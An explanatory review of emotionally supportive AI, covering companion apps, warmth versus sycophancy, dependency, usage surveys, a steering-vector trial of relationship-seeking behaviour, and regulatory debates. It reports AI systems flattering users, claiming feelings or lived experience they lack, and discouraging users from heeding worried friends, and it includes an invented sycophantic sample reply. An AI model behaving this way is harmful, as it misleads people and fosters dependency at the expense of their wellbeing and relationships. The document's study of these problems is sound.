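# Emotionally supportive AI and the line between encouragement and dependency

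## What emotionally supportive AI is, and what dependency means

Emotionally supportive AI is software that responds to a person's feelings, usually in conversation, with comfort, encouragement or company. Companies sell some of it for this purpose. Much of the rest is ordinary chat assistants, which people start using for tasks like fixing an email and later talk to about their problems. Few people object to a single kind reply, but there is disagreement about whether repeated use leaves people better off, and how a company or regulator could distinguish users who benefit from those who keep coming back but get little from it.

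People confided in computers long before today's models. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by rephrasing users' sentences as questions. He was disturbed by how readily people opened up to such a simple program. In 2017 the entrepreneur Eugenia Kuyda launched Replika, a consumer product built on the same tendency, after she had made a chatbot from a dead friend's text messages.

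### The products

The Virginia state report *2026 AI Chatbots Report* sorts chatbots into general-purpose assistants, task-specific bots and models that companies market for social purposes. The task-specific group includes therapy apps such as Wysa, which lead users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that teaches people to notice and test their own thoughts. It also includes tutors such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which use encouragement to support learning. Some care devices are similar, such as ElliQ, a tabletop robot that chats with older people who live alone and reminds them to take their medicine.

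A companion chatbot is built to sustain a personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or character. Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A general-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, handles many tasks. Its makers did not originally design it for emotional support, but people use it for that anyway. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions to find out why. The reasons are mostly practical: the assistant is available at any hour, is anonymous and does not judge, and the user owes it nothing afterwards.

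Companionship is therefore "a mode of use, not only a product category" (Linthicum, 2026, *AI Companions*). A rule that covers only products sold as companions would miss most of the emotional use that surveys find. Product categories still affect incentives. A firm that sells only the relationship has a more direct stake in the strength of the bond than a firm whose customers mainly want help with spreadsheets.

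### One message, four replies

Suppose someone writes to an AI late at night, "My best friend didn't invite me to her birthday. I think she's done with me." The AI could answer in at least four ways (the replies are invented).

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Neutral | "There are several possible reasons, including a limit on numbers. You could ask her." |
| Warm | "That sounds painful, coming from someone so close. One party doesn't tell you she's done with you, though. Do you want to work out how to ask her?" |
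| Sycophantic | "You're right, she's done with you. After all you put into that friendship, she never deserved you." |
| Relationship-seeking | "That makes me sad. I was thinking about you all day, and I would never leave you out. Stay and talk to me tonight?" |

*Warmth* is a style of response that shows care, understanding and good will towards the user. The warm reply here also gently disagrees with the user. *Sycophancy* is affirming what a user says or believes whether or not it is warranted. A sycophantic reply here would agree that the friendship is over, though nothing in the message warrants that conclusion. Researchers have studied empirically how far training can separate warmth from sycophancy.

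*Relationship-seeking behaviour* is conduct by which an AI presents itself as a social partner. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports a large trial of the behaviour's effects, lists its components as humour and personality, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience, gradual self-disclosure and signs of investment in the other person. The invented reply includes several of these in three sentences. Real cases are less obvious. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts "I am so sorry you are going through this" as relationship-building, but many people would call that ordinary politeness, so any test that relies on wording alone will have trouble with such cases.

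### Use, reliance, attachment, dependency

*Use* is how often and how long someone talks to an AI. *Reliance* is counting on it for something, such as calming nerves before job interviews, and a person can rely on a tool without caring about it. *Attachment* is an emotional bond, which people show by seeking closeness, taking comfort and feeling distress at separation. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by how sad people felt when their conversations ended. They also asked whether people felt understood, felt comfortable sharing personal things, and wanted to discuss problems with the AI between sessions.

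Attachment is not harmful in itself. People become attached to friends, pets and therapists, and missing them is part of the bond. Kirk and colleagues point out that in long human relationships, the early excitement fades while healthy attachment deepens, because people keep getting something from the relationship. So we can conclude very little from a finding that users would be upset to lose a chatbot until we also know what they get from it and what they give up.

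*Emotional dependency* (many papers write "emotional dependence") is continued reliance on an AI for emotional needs when it brings no benefit or harms the person's wellbeing, self-direction or human relationships. A widower and a student, for example, might each talk to a chatbot every evening and be distressed if it shut down. The widower sleeps better because of it and has started seeing his old colleagues again. The student stays up until three, no longer feels any better afterwards, and has stopped answering friends. Only the student is dependent, even though their use and attachment look alike in the company's logs.

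The student's case also involves *displacement*, in which time with an AI, or help from it, replaces contact with people. It also involves a distinction psychologists draw between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. Liking and wanting usually rise and fall together, but in severe addictions people pursue something they enjoy less and less.

*Engineered dependency* is emotional dependency that a product's design foreseeably produces or exploits, for instance to lengthen use or sell subscriptions. "Foreseeably" means that the company could have known this would happen, whether or not anyone meant harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes causal chains of this kind, from causes such as badly chosen optimisation targets to harms such as reduced autonomy, as hypotheses for others to test.

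Dependency is harder to measure than to define. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, yet existing questionnaires for AI dependence did not score them as dependent. This may be partly because the word means different things. The young adults spoke mostly of constant use, efficiency and handing over tasks, and even those who called themselves dependent gave a median rating of only 2 out of 5 to the statement that they used chatbots to manage their feelings. This kind of reliance raises real concerns about skills and confidence, but it is mostly not emotional dependency. Milton and colleagues also warn against the opposite error of treating ordinary habits as symptoms, which can happen when criteria are borrowed from substance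 addiction.

### Why models become warm

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages in training a chatbot's underlying model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. It can then continue an insult as easily as a letter of condolence. In post-training, developers push it towards "good" responses, partly by showing it ideal answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which a second model grades its answers and training makes the kinds that score well more likely.

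Developers can deliberately train a model to be warm during post-training. In 2024, Anthropic described a method it calls character training, in which developers list the traits they want, such as curiosity or open-mindedness. The model generates several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit those traits, and the rankings become training data. The developer chooses the character and can, in principle, write limits into it.

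A model can also become warm without anyone specifying it. Much post-training uses people's ratings of replies. A user or a paid rater compares two answers, and the model learns to produce more like the preferred one. The rating usually covers a single conversation. Someone who has just been left out of a birthday party may well prefer the model to take her side or say it missed her, and nobody asks her a month later whether a year of such replies would be good for her. Kirk and colleagues argue that relationship-seeking AI looks most appealing in single interactions, since in their trial the appeal faded with repetition. If they are right, a company could engineer dependency without meaning to, by optimising for satisfaction.

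Models grew more sociable over the period researchers have measured. Kirk and colleagues had an AI grader score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by almost one point a year. Karnam and colleagues found that human-like language rose from about 30% of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2024 to around 60% by late 2025, while users addressed it as a person about as often as before. Their measure is broad enough to count first-person pronouns, so the ten-point scores are better evidence. Neither result shows how much of the rise came from ratings and how much from deliberate choices about character.

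### How many people do this

Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues surveyed a census-representative sample of 2,028 UK adults. In the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI at least once for company, social contact or emotional support, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used a product designed for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant. Kirk and colleagues do not say which group these last two percentages describe, but it is presumably the people who had sought support, since 68% is far more than 33%.

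American figures are similar. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with models such as ChatGPT. A third of those, or about 9% of all adult internet users, consider the bot a friend.

Estimates of how many young people use AI this way depend heavily on the question asked. A Pew survey found that 12% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation, according to *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), which excerpts a 404 Media article. About 93% of the same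 young people reported at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those with an AI companion must also have such a friendship.

OpenAI's own data look puzzling by comparison. Chatterji and colleagues classified about a million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% concerned games and role play.

Both sets of figures can be true because surveys count people and OpenAI counted messages. A woman who sends ChatGPT 3,650 messages a year, an average of ten a day, might confide in it on two bad evenings, sending thirty messages each time. She would belong to the British third, even though those sixty messages are 1.6% of her total.

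Studies that follow the same individuals show that many people use AI for companionship, but that this makes up a small share of their use. Karnam and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of them treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month, but such exchanges averaged 9.1% of a person's total. Much of that companion use was role play. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 active American users for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. Only a fifth had never used AI for social purposes, but relationships and personal reflection made up 3.2% of the topics in their conversations.

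The 1.9% is probably also a little low as a measure of emotional use. It counts messages by topic, and a separate classification found that 11% of messages expressed views or feelings without asking for anything. Chatterji and colleagues drew one message from each sampled conversation, so a long, confiding conversation counts no more than a one-line translation, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) finds that personal conversations tend to run longer. Their sample also excludes users who said they were under 18. Even so, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages sent daily in June 2025 is about 50 million messages a day.

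### Reading the evidence

A *randomised trial* assigns people to conditions by chance. With enough participants, the groups start out alike in loneliness and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition. Zhao and colleagues assigned their 625 users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group.

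A *standard deviation* is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average, and researchers use it to compare results from different questionnaires. By a rough convention in psychology, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In a ranking of 100 people by loneliness, an effect of 0.10 would move a person from the middle to about 46th place. Hardly anyone would notice that change in a friend, but it could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

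A *correlational study* observes what people already do. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a study of ChatGPT users, reports that very heavy use goes with more self-reported signs of dependence. Heavy use may cause the dependence, dependent people may use ChatGPT more, or loneliness may cause both. The study's 28-day randomised trial of close to 1,000 people found the same correlation. This doesn't establish causation either, because the researchers assigned the settings in which people used ChatGPT but let participants decide how long to talk.

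Trials report averages, which can hide the experience of a small group of users. MIT Media Lab notes that emotionally expressive use is concentrated in such a group. Recruitment can make this problem worse. To join the study by Zhao and colleagues, people had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably turned away some of the users who would have found it hardest to stop.

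## Four views on how close an AI should come to its users

Most people who write about emotionally supportive AI think it is acceptable for a chatbot to be kind. They disagree about how close that kindness may come to friendship or romance, for which users, and who should decide. Some would make warm AI widely available because human care is scarce. Others would keep simulated relationships away from children and discourage them among adults. A third group would allow warmth but ban designs that exploit attachment, and a fourth would leave the decision to adult users and to parents. Few of the writers below hold only one of these views.

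### Warm AI as extra care

Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *In praise of empathic AI*, set aside whether a machine can empathise at all. The four of them, three psychologists and a philosopher, ask what its expressions of empathy do for the person who receives them. Roughly, they reason as follows:

1. People benefit from feeling heard and cared for.
2. Many cannot get enough of this from other people.
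3. An AI can give them the feeling at any hour, and it does not tire, avoid strangers or favour its own ethnic group, as human empathisers tend to.

If all three claims hold, warm AI could relieve much suffering. The claims about tiredness and bias are tentative because they rest partly on the authors' own prompting of ChatGPT. The claim that empathy is scarce is easier to defend. Empathy takes effort, and *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that health workers may hold some back to avoid burning out, in services already short of staff.

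Paul Bloom argues that AI company is worth exploring for lonely people who have no one else. In *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025), he writes that the rich can pay for company, but there is not enough money or manpower to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day. His example in *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (Nautilus, 2025) is an 80-year-old woman with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself. Bloom thinks loneliness, like hunger, is normally useful because it pushes people to call a friend or become better company. Someone who cannot act on it only suffers, and he thinks refusing even to explore AI company for her begins to look "almost cruel".

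On this reasoning, a ban takes comfort away without replacing it. TechRadar's *'Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful'* takes its title from a therapist whom the magazine asked about China's new restrictions on AI companions. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026) reports that when the restrictions took effect in July 2026, some users mourned personas they had modelled on dead relatives. Their grief counts against the ban, though it does not prove that the personas were doing them good.

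The cognitive scientist Molly Crockett objects that studies comparing written replies from people and machines are rigged, because people in trouble want care from someone who is part of their lives. Inzlicht and Cameron, in *AI Alarmism Trades on Fear, Not Facts*, answer that she compares AI with an idealised human. Real friends and therapists are sometimes distracted or half-hearted, and people who are housebound or live far from services may have neither. They also liken today's alarm to early fears about the telephone. A reader commented under the essay that a telephone connects two people, whereas empathic AI mostly takes the place of one. The reader's argument is stronger than the telephone comparison, but Inzlicht and Cameron are right that Crockett compares AI with an idealised human.

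A more damaging objection is that the people with the strongest claim to an AI's comfort may also be the most exposed to dependency. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, who argue that AI companions could deepen social inequality. A person with plenty of friends can use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation, but for an isolated person it may become their whole social life.

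Defenders can reply that for someone with no prospect of company, the alternative to a chatbot is nobody. That reply works for Bloom's example, but much less well for a lonely 25-year-old who has just moved to a new city and could still make friends there. Bloom largely concedes this. He wants companions available to those who need them most, but worries that everyone else, especially the young, will lose the motivation that loneliness provides.

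In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) see both promise and danger in generative chatbots. Digital mental health programs without human guidance can lose as many as 96% of their users. Generative chatbots hold people's attention by responding to their emotions, which could help more of the people who need treatment get it. Bockting and colleagues fear that the same responsiveness could also lead to a public health crisis of emotional over-reliance. They want widely used chatbots to be tested independently before release, as medical devices are.

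### Keeping simulated relationships from children, and limiting them for adults

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, has studied people's feelings for machines since the late 1970s. In *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, she says empathy means putting yourself in someone's place, caring that you are there and committing to stay. In her view, a chatbot takes no risk and has no life in which the user plays a part, so it can offer only "pretend empathy". She also thinks people need the friction of dealing with others who disagree with them and want things in return. In Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023), she complains that screens have accustomed people to "the feeling of intimacy without the demands of reciprocity".

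*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) gives a practical reason why reciprocity matters even if the comfort feels the same. People learn from another person's empathy how close they are to her and what they can expect from her later. If a colleague stays an hour after work to hear about your divorce, you learn that you can probably call her next month. You can't learn this from a chatbot's identical words, because it gives up nothing to say them and says them to everybody.

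Shastry, Fernandes and Gray (2025), in *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness*, predict that if an AI always supplies sympathy on request, adults will stop seeking it from each other and, in time, stop giving it. In their view, asking a friend for sympathy is an imposition, and the friend often gives unwelcome advice instead.

There are two good replies. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy in cognitive terms, as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Requiring an AI to also feel something holds it to a stricter standard than doctors. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* responds to the psychologist Anat Perry by arguing that the value of empathy does not depend only on the recipient's attitude to whoever offers it. For example, some people distrust psychologists, but that does not make therapy less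 valuable.

The medical definition suits a triage bot better than a companion, since commitment is a large part of what people want from a friend. If a patient's distrust does not make therapy worthless, then by the same reasoning a Replika user's conviction that it cares for her does not make the care real. Turkle establishes that an AI companion falls short of friendship. To show that it does harm, she also needs to show that people accept it *instead of* friendship, which is a factual claim.

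Turkle tries to persuade adults to act as "empowered consumers", keep phones out of the kitchen and the bedroom, and make time for conversation. She calls for prohibition only for children, because an adult who relies on a chatbot may lose practice at a skill, but a child may never acquire it. *Artificial Intimacy*, Cooperman's (2026) review of Turkle's new book of the same name, retells her story of an eight-year-old in Chicago who uses one phone to talk to ChatGPT and to his grandparents in China. He thinks they are the same kind of thing, personalities you can reach by phone.

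Common Sense Media, a non-profit that rates media for families, wants nobody under 18 to use AI companions. Its chief executive, Steyer (2025), sets out this position in *Why AI 'Companions' Are Not Kids' Friends*. One reason is that young children can struggle to tell fantasy from reality, while teenagers are prone to one-sided attachments and may use a companion to avoid the work of real relationships, according to The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025). Another is how the products behave. In the tests behind Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*, companions often claimed to be real and to eat or sleep, and when testers said friends were worried about them, the companions discouraged them from listening. Stansbury (2026), in *The age of AI companionship is here*, compares AI companions to driving and drinking, for which societies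 already set minimum ages, and argues that access to powerful experiences should come with guidance.

In contrast, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, observes that children have long formed bonds with Elmo and pop stars, often to their benefit. It argues that a ban would cut some children off from support when no trusted adult is available and require adults to prove their age.

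But the comparison with television is weak, because Elmo does not answer back. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, stresses that each companion's reply appears to fit the young person's own words, needs and timing. This difference does not quite justify banning companions for under-18s, because the same study concludes that companions can expand or narrow a teenager's social world depending on how the teenager uses them. By Common Sense's own figures, 80% of teenage companion users still spend more time with real friends. The same figures show that those aged 13 and 14 trust a companion's advice more than older teenagers do, a difference that a single age limit ignores.

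Common Sense has also had trouble limiting its rule to one kind of product. In 2025 Steyer contrasted companions with better-known tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a separate assessment, Common Sense Media found ChatGPT useful for teenagers' learning but told them not to use it for companionship or mental health advice. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that by October 2026 Common Sense was urging OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. The change is understandable because most emotional use happens on general-purpose assistants, but such a broad ban would also prevent teenagers from using ChatGPT for homework.

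### Is comfort deceptive when the user knows it comes from a machine?

Inzlicht and colleagues praise empathic AI but say that deploying it without telling people what it is would be "dishonest and manipulative". Turkle does not think telling them is enough. Cooperman quotes her as saying that "whenever a program says 'I,' it's a deception".

The answer depends a good deal on the sentence. "That sounds painful", in the warm reply to the person left out of a friend's birthday, makes a claim about her situation and none about the AI. "That makes me sad" claims a feeling. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* grants that AI can recognise emotions but holds that it does not share them, so a reply that seems to share an experience is "untruthful" however well it reads. "I was thinking about you all day" is worse still, because it reports something that never happened. A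 notice at the top of the screen does not make either sentence true. (This assumes that today's models feel nothing, as Bloom says outright. Inzlicht and colleagues leave the question alone.)

A false sentence need not deceive anyone, though, as when an actor says one in a play. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (2026) cites the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh for the view that the illusion is not necessarily wrong when users knowingly engage with it as an illusion, for instance as entertainment. Inzlicht and colleagues similarly compare chatbots with characters on television.

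The comparison gets weaker the longer the relationship lasts. A film ends after two hours, and it does not respond to what a viewer confides or advise her about her marriage. Someone can know that Replika is software and still turn down an invitation because it told her it would miss her. Marchegiani, cited in the same review, suggests that the main problem is "anthropomorphic false beliefs" and their effect on a person's autonomy, whether or not anybody meant to mislead. This view fits such cases better, and it shifts attention from designers' motives to what users come to believe and do, which researchers can study.

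*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats a system that pretends to care as deceptive and therefore problematic, unless a large enough gain outweighs the deception. Bloom's example of a person with dementia is the hardest case, because she may gain more than anyone else and also be the least able to keep in mind what she is talking to. Young children have the same difficulty, but the deception is harder to excuse because, unlike her, they have other people. Disclosing that the chatbot is an AI removes most of the deception for an adult who understands the disclosure and whose chatbot claims no feelings or life of its own, but much less of it for anyone else.

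### Allowing warmth, forbidding exploitation

Another group of writers thinks the argument about friendship is a distraction. In their view, people are free to become attached to whatever they like, and the harm comes from products designed to create dependency. Companies choose those designs, so the law can forbid them. Just Security argues that such a product can do harm even if it never mentions suicide and always discloses that it is a machine, and that adults need protection as well as children. For minors it goes further and seems to welcome China's outright ban on virtual partners and relatives, which puts it in agreement with Common Sense there.

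Some of these writers describe a better companion. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends "secure, non-needy attachment", so that a user can leave easily, and support for conversations with two or more people, so that using the AI doesn't always take time away from humans. A companion might also take long breaks or come to an end, as some Tamagotchi virtual pets departed once their owners had raised them successfully. A company that sells monthly subscriptions has little reason to build any of this voluntarily, which is part of the case for a rule.

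In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) examines a proposed European law that takes this approach for minors. But it may be hard to say where attachment ends and exploitation begins. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. No single message looks harmful, yet over months the child may come to rely on it at the expense of other people. Removing the memory is not a simple fix, because a chatbot that forgets yesterday's conversation also forgets that the child talked about suicide. Even if a bot never calls itself a friend, consistently empathic and agreeable replies can feel like a relationship.

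Just Security admits that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency", but argues that the problem is real even if the line is hard to draw. That is fair, but only some conduct is easy to condemn, such as a bot that acts upset when a child leaves or presents itself as irreplaceable. A vague rule leaves companies to judge the many less obvious cases. China's rule was meant to prevent exploitation while allowing companionship, but the country's two biggest AI apps responded by shutting down user-built personas altogether, which removed much of the companionship they offered.

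### Letting adults choose

One argument for leaving adults alone is that people differ. An official who restricts a chatbot to protect the student in the earlier example also restricts it for the widower, who can judge much better than the official how to spend his evenings. Adults are also free to devote their affection to things that others consider a waste. Bloom leans toward this view when he writes that nobody will be forced into an AI friendship and that users can ask for less flattery and more pushback.

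ITIF offers policy proposals, though it writes mainly about children and mentions adult choice only in passing. It argues that "harm" is so subjective that a general duty to prevent it would invite lawsuits and lead companies to remove useful material on suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. It also argues that age checks would compromise adults' privacy. ITIF prefers parental controls, including a "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device to signal that its user is a minor. It would add narrow safeguards for documented dangers, such as referral to crisis services when a child mentions suicide, and professional standards for bots that do the work of therapists. It opposes bans, compulsory time limits and rules against sycophancy.

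The obvious weakness is that a product can shape the preference it then satisfies. ITIF defends sycophancy partly on the ground that users prefer it. But someone may prefer the flattering reply every night for a year and still regret that year. If users keep wanting these replies without liking them, continued use is poor evidence that they are choosing well. Disclosure is of limited help because users learn from it that they are talking to a machine, but little about how the product influences them. ITIF itself considers warning labels and disclosures mostly ineffective. Its better remedies, parents and digital literacy lessons, do not reach an isolated 45-year-old man.

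A defender of choice can reply that advertising shapes preferences too, that a state which overrode every preference a company had influenced would leave adults few decisions of their own, and that intimate conversation is an especially bad place to start. This seems right about bans on whole products but is less persuasive about particular manipulative features. ITIF concedes that some features, including timed rewards, exploit children's inability to see that they are being manipulated, and it counts a companion that turns "sad" or "emotionally distant" when a user skips a day among the harmful ones. ITIF would let parents turn the feature off, whereas Just Security would have the law remove it. ITIF does not explain why the same feature should be acceptable once the user turns 18 and parents no longer control it.

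### Where the views part

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much a state may protect adults from their own choices. Much of it depends on questions that evidence can at least partly answer.

1. Does relationship-seeking behaviour make people want an AI more without doing them more good? If so, continued use says little about benefit, and the argument from adult choice loses much of its force.
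2. Does AI displace people? Turkle and Shastry and colleagues depend on the answer being yes. Inzlicht and Cameron expect AI to supplement human care, and the truth may differ between isolated users and everyone else.
3. Can developers make an AI warm without making it flatter? Those who would permit warmth and forbid exploitation assume that they can. ITIF doubts that anyone can even define sycophancy well enough to regulate it.
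4. Does the setting change the answer? A therapy app, a tutor and a care robot each have a purpose beyond the bond itself, and often a professional nearby. A companion app usually has neither.
5. Does the harm lie in features that an inspector could find, such as guilt-tripping at goodbye, or in the build-up of individually harmless messages that Roeingh describes?
6. Can a rule separate attachment from dependency? It would have to be precise enough that companies do not simply shut everything down, and broad enough to cover general-purpose assistants.

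## Does an AI that acts like a friend make people want it more?

Relationship-seeking behaviour seems to make people want an AI somewhat more, without leaving them any better off. The main evidence is a trial published in December 2025 by Kirk and colleagues, largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI.

The question is older than today's chatbots. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions, cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard, which found that deliberate relationship-building could affect how much people liked and trusted a program and how willing they were to keep using it. Kirk and colleagues later varied the behaviour by degrees and tracked pleasure and desire separately over time.

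### Turning the behaviour up and down

The researchers wanted to make one model more or less relationship-seeking while changing as little else as possible. They used a *steering vector*, which alters the model's internal calculations, rather than written instructions such as "be warm", which a participant can undo by asking for something different.

1. As a model processes a conversation, each of its layers represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers called activations.
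2. Researchers collect pairs of replies to the same message, one with the trait and one without. For the person left out of a birthday party, a pair might be "That makes me sad, I was thinking about you all day" and "There are several possible reasons." Kirk and colleagues had language models write thousands of examples.
3. Researchers then look for a direction in the activations that separates the two kinds of reply. The simplest way, as in Anthropic's *persona vectors*, is to take the difference between the activations when the model shows the trait and when it does not. Kirk and colleagues trained their vector instead. An algorithm adjusted its numbers until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the other reply more likely.
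4. During a live conversation, software multiplies the vector by a number, λ (lambda), and adds the result to the activations at one layer: new activations = old activations + λ × vector.

Suppose three of the activations are 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5, and the matching numbers in the vector are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6 (all invented). With λ at 0.5, the activations become 2.2, −0.9 and 0.2. With λ at 0, the model behaves as usual. In the trial, λ ran from −1, the coldest and most formal setting, to +1, the most relationship-seeking.

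Steering requires access to a model's internals, so the team used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. In a preliminary study of 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent. When simulated users asked it to change its style midway through a conversation, its score moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given only written instructions.

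The method has a serious drawback because the vector changes several things at once. The 297 people judged the model partly on how warm it seemed, so warmth rose along with claims of feelings and of a life. Sycophancy also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5 on a standard test, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of λ. The trial therefore compares a warm, relationship-seeking and probably more flattering AI with a cold one. It does not show how people would respond to an AI that was warm but claimed no feelings.

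### Four weeks of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, a topic area (emotional and personal matters, or debates about UK policy), and an AI with or without memory of earlier conversations. About 400 people got each value of λ. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

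The table compares the two positive values of λ with the two negative ones in the four-week trial. All but the last two rows use scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 points |
| Engaging | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations end | +6.0 points |
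| Reliance on the AI and its advice | +2.7 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

The relationship-seeking models' lead in engagingness fell steeply over time, which the averages don't show. After the first conversation, participants rated these models 11 points more engaging than the others. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk by 62%, to 4 points. About half of the change came from people tiring of the relationship-seeking models, whose ratings dropped by 0.17 points a session, and the rest from people growing to like the colder models, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session.

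By contrast, sadness about the conversations ending increased. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. Agreement rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. However, most of the rise came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people were in effect answering a different question. Some may also have been sorry to lose a routine that paid £12 an hour. Neither explanation accounts for the 6-point gap between the models, because the study ended the same way for everyone and participants were assigned to models at random.

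The researchers also wanted a measure that did not rely on self-reports. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who stayed to say goodbye were not paid for the extra time. 44% said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because some people say goodbye to a machine out of politeness, as they say "please" to it. Goodbyes were most common with moderately relationship-seeking models, but the coldest model also got many, so the relationship-seeking models as a group did not differ significantly from the rest. The doubling may also reflect differences that existed from the start, because people were not randomly assigned to the four-week trial or the single-session study.

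Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. A strongly relationship-seeking AI put people off, whereas in most addictions a larger dose makes dependence worse. This is only mildly reassuring, since a company has no reason to make its AI that extreme. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as their own at λ = 0.27, more than halfway to the peak.

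### No gain in wellbeing

Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood immediately after a conversation by 2.5 points out of 100 more than colder models did, but this difference shrank over the month. For emotional health, a combined score made up mostly of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the estimated difference was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. That rules out even an effect that psychologists would call small, at least on average and over four weeks.

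After a month, people who had talked about their feelings had emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who had argued about policy. In a ranking of 100 people, that would move someone in the middle by about two places. The emotional conversations may not have done any harm, because compared with people who had a single session, those who talked about feelings had hardly changed, while those who debated policy had improved by 0.09 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people could have spent the time on something that did them more good. This is reasonable, but it relies on the same non-random comparison between the two studies.

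### Personal conversation also increases demand

Talking about feelings raised people's intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points, while relationship-seeking behaviour by the AI raised it by 5.8. The topic of conversation may therefore matter at least as much as whether the AI acts like a friend.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found something similar with ordinary assistants. In two experiments, people recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with a person or an AI. The researchers then assigned partners at random, so many people got the one they had not chosen. They instructed the AI, GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, to be supportive and empathetic. After five minutes of texting, people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to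 the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, even if they had originally chosen a human. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, preferences shifted towards AI only when conversations turned personal.

People whose preferences change after one good conversation may simply be learning. Someone who expects a canned reply and gets a thoughtful one has good reason to come back, and the experiments don't show that anyone became dependent. But these assistants had no instructions to act as friends, so the results make it less likely that demand would stop growing if chatbots no longer claimed to have feelings.

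### Liking, wanting and the 23%

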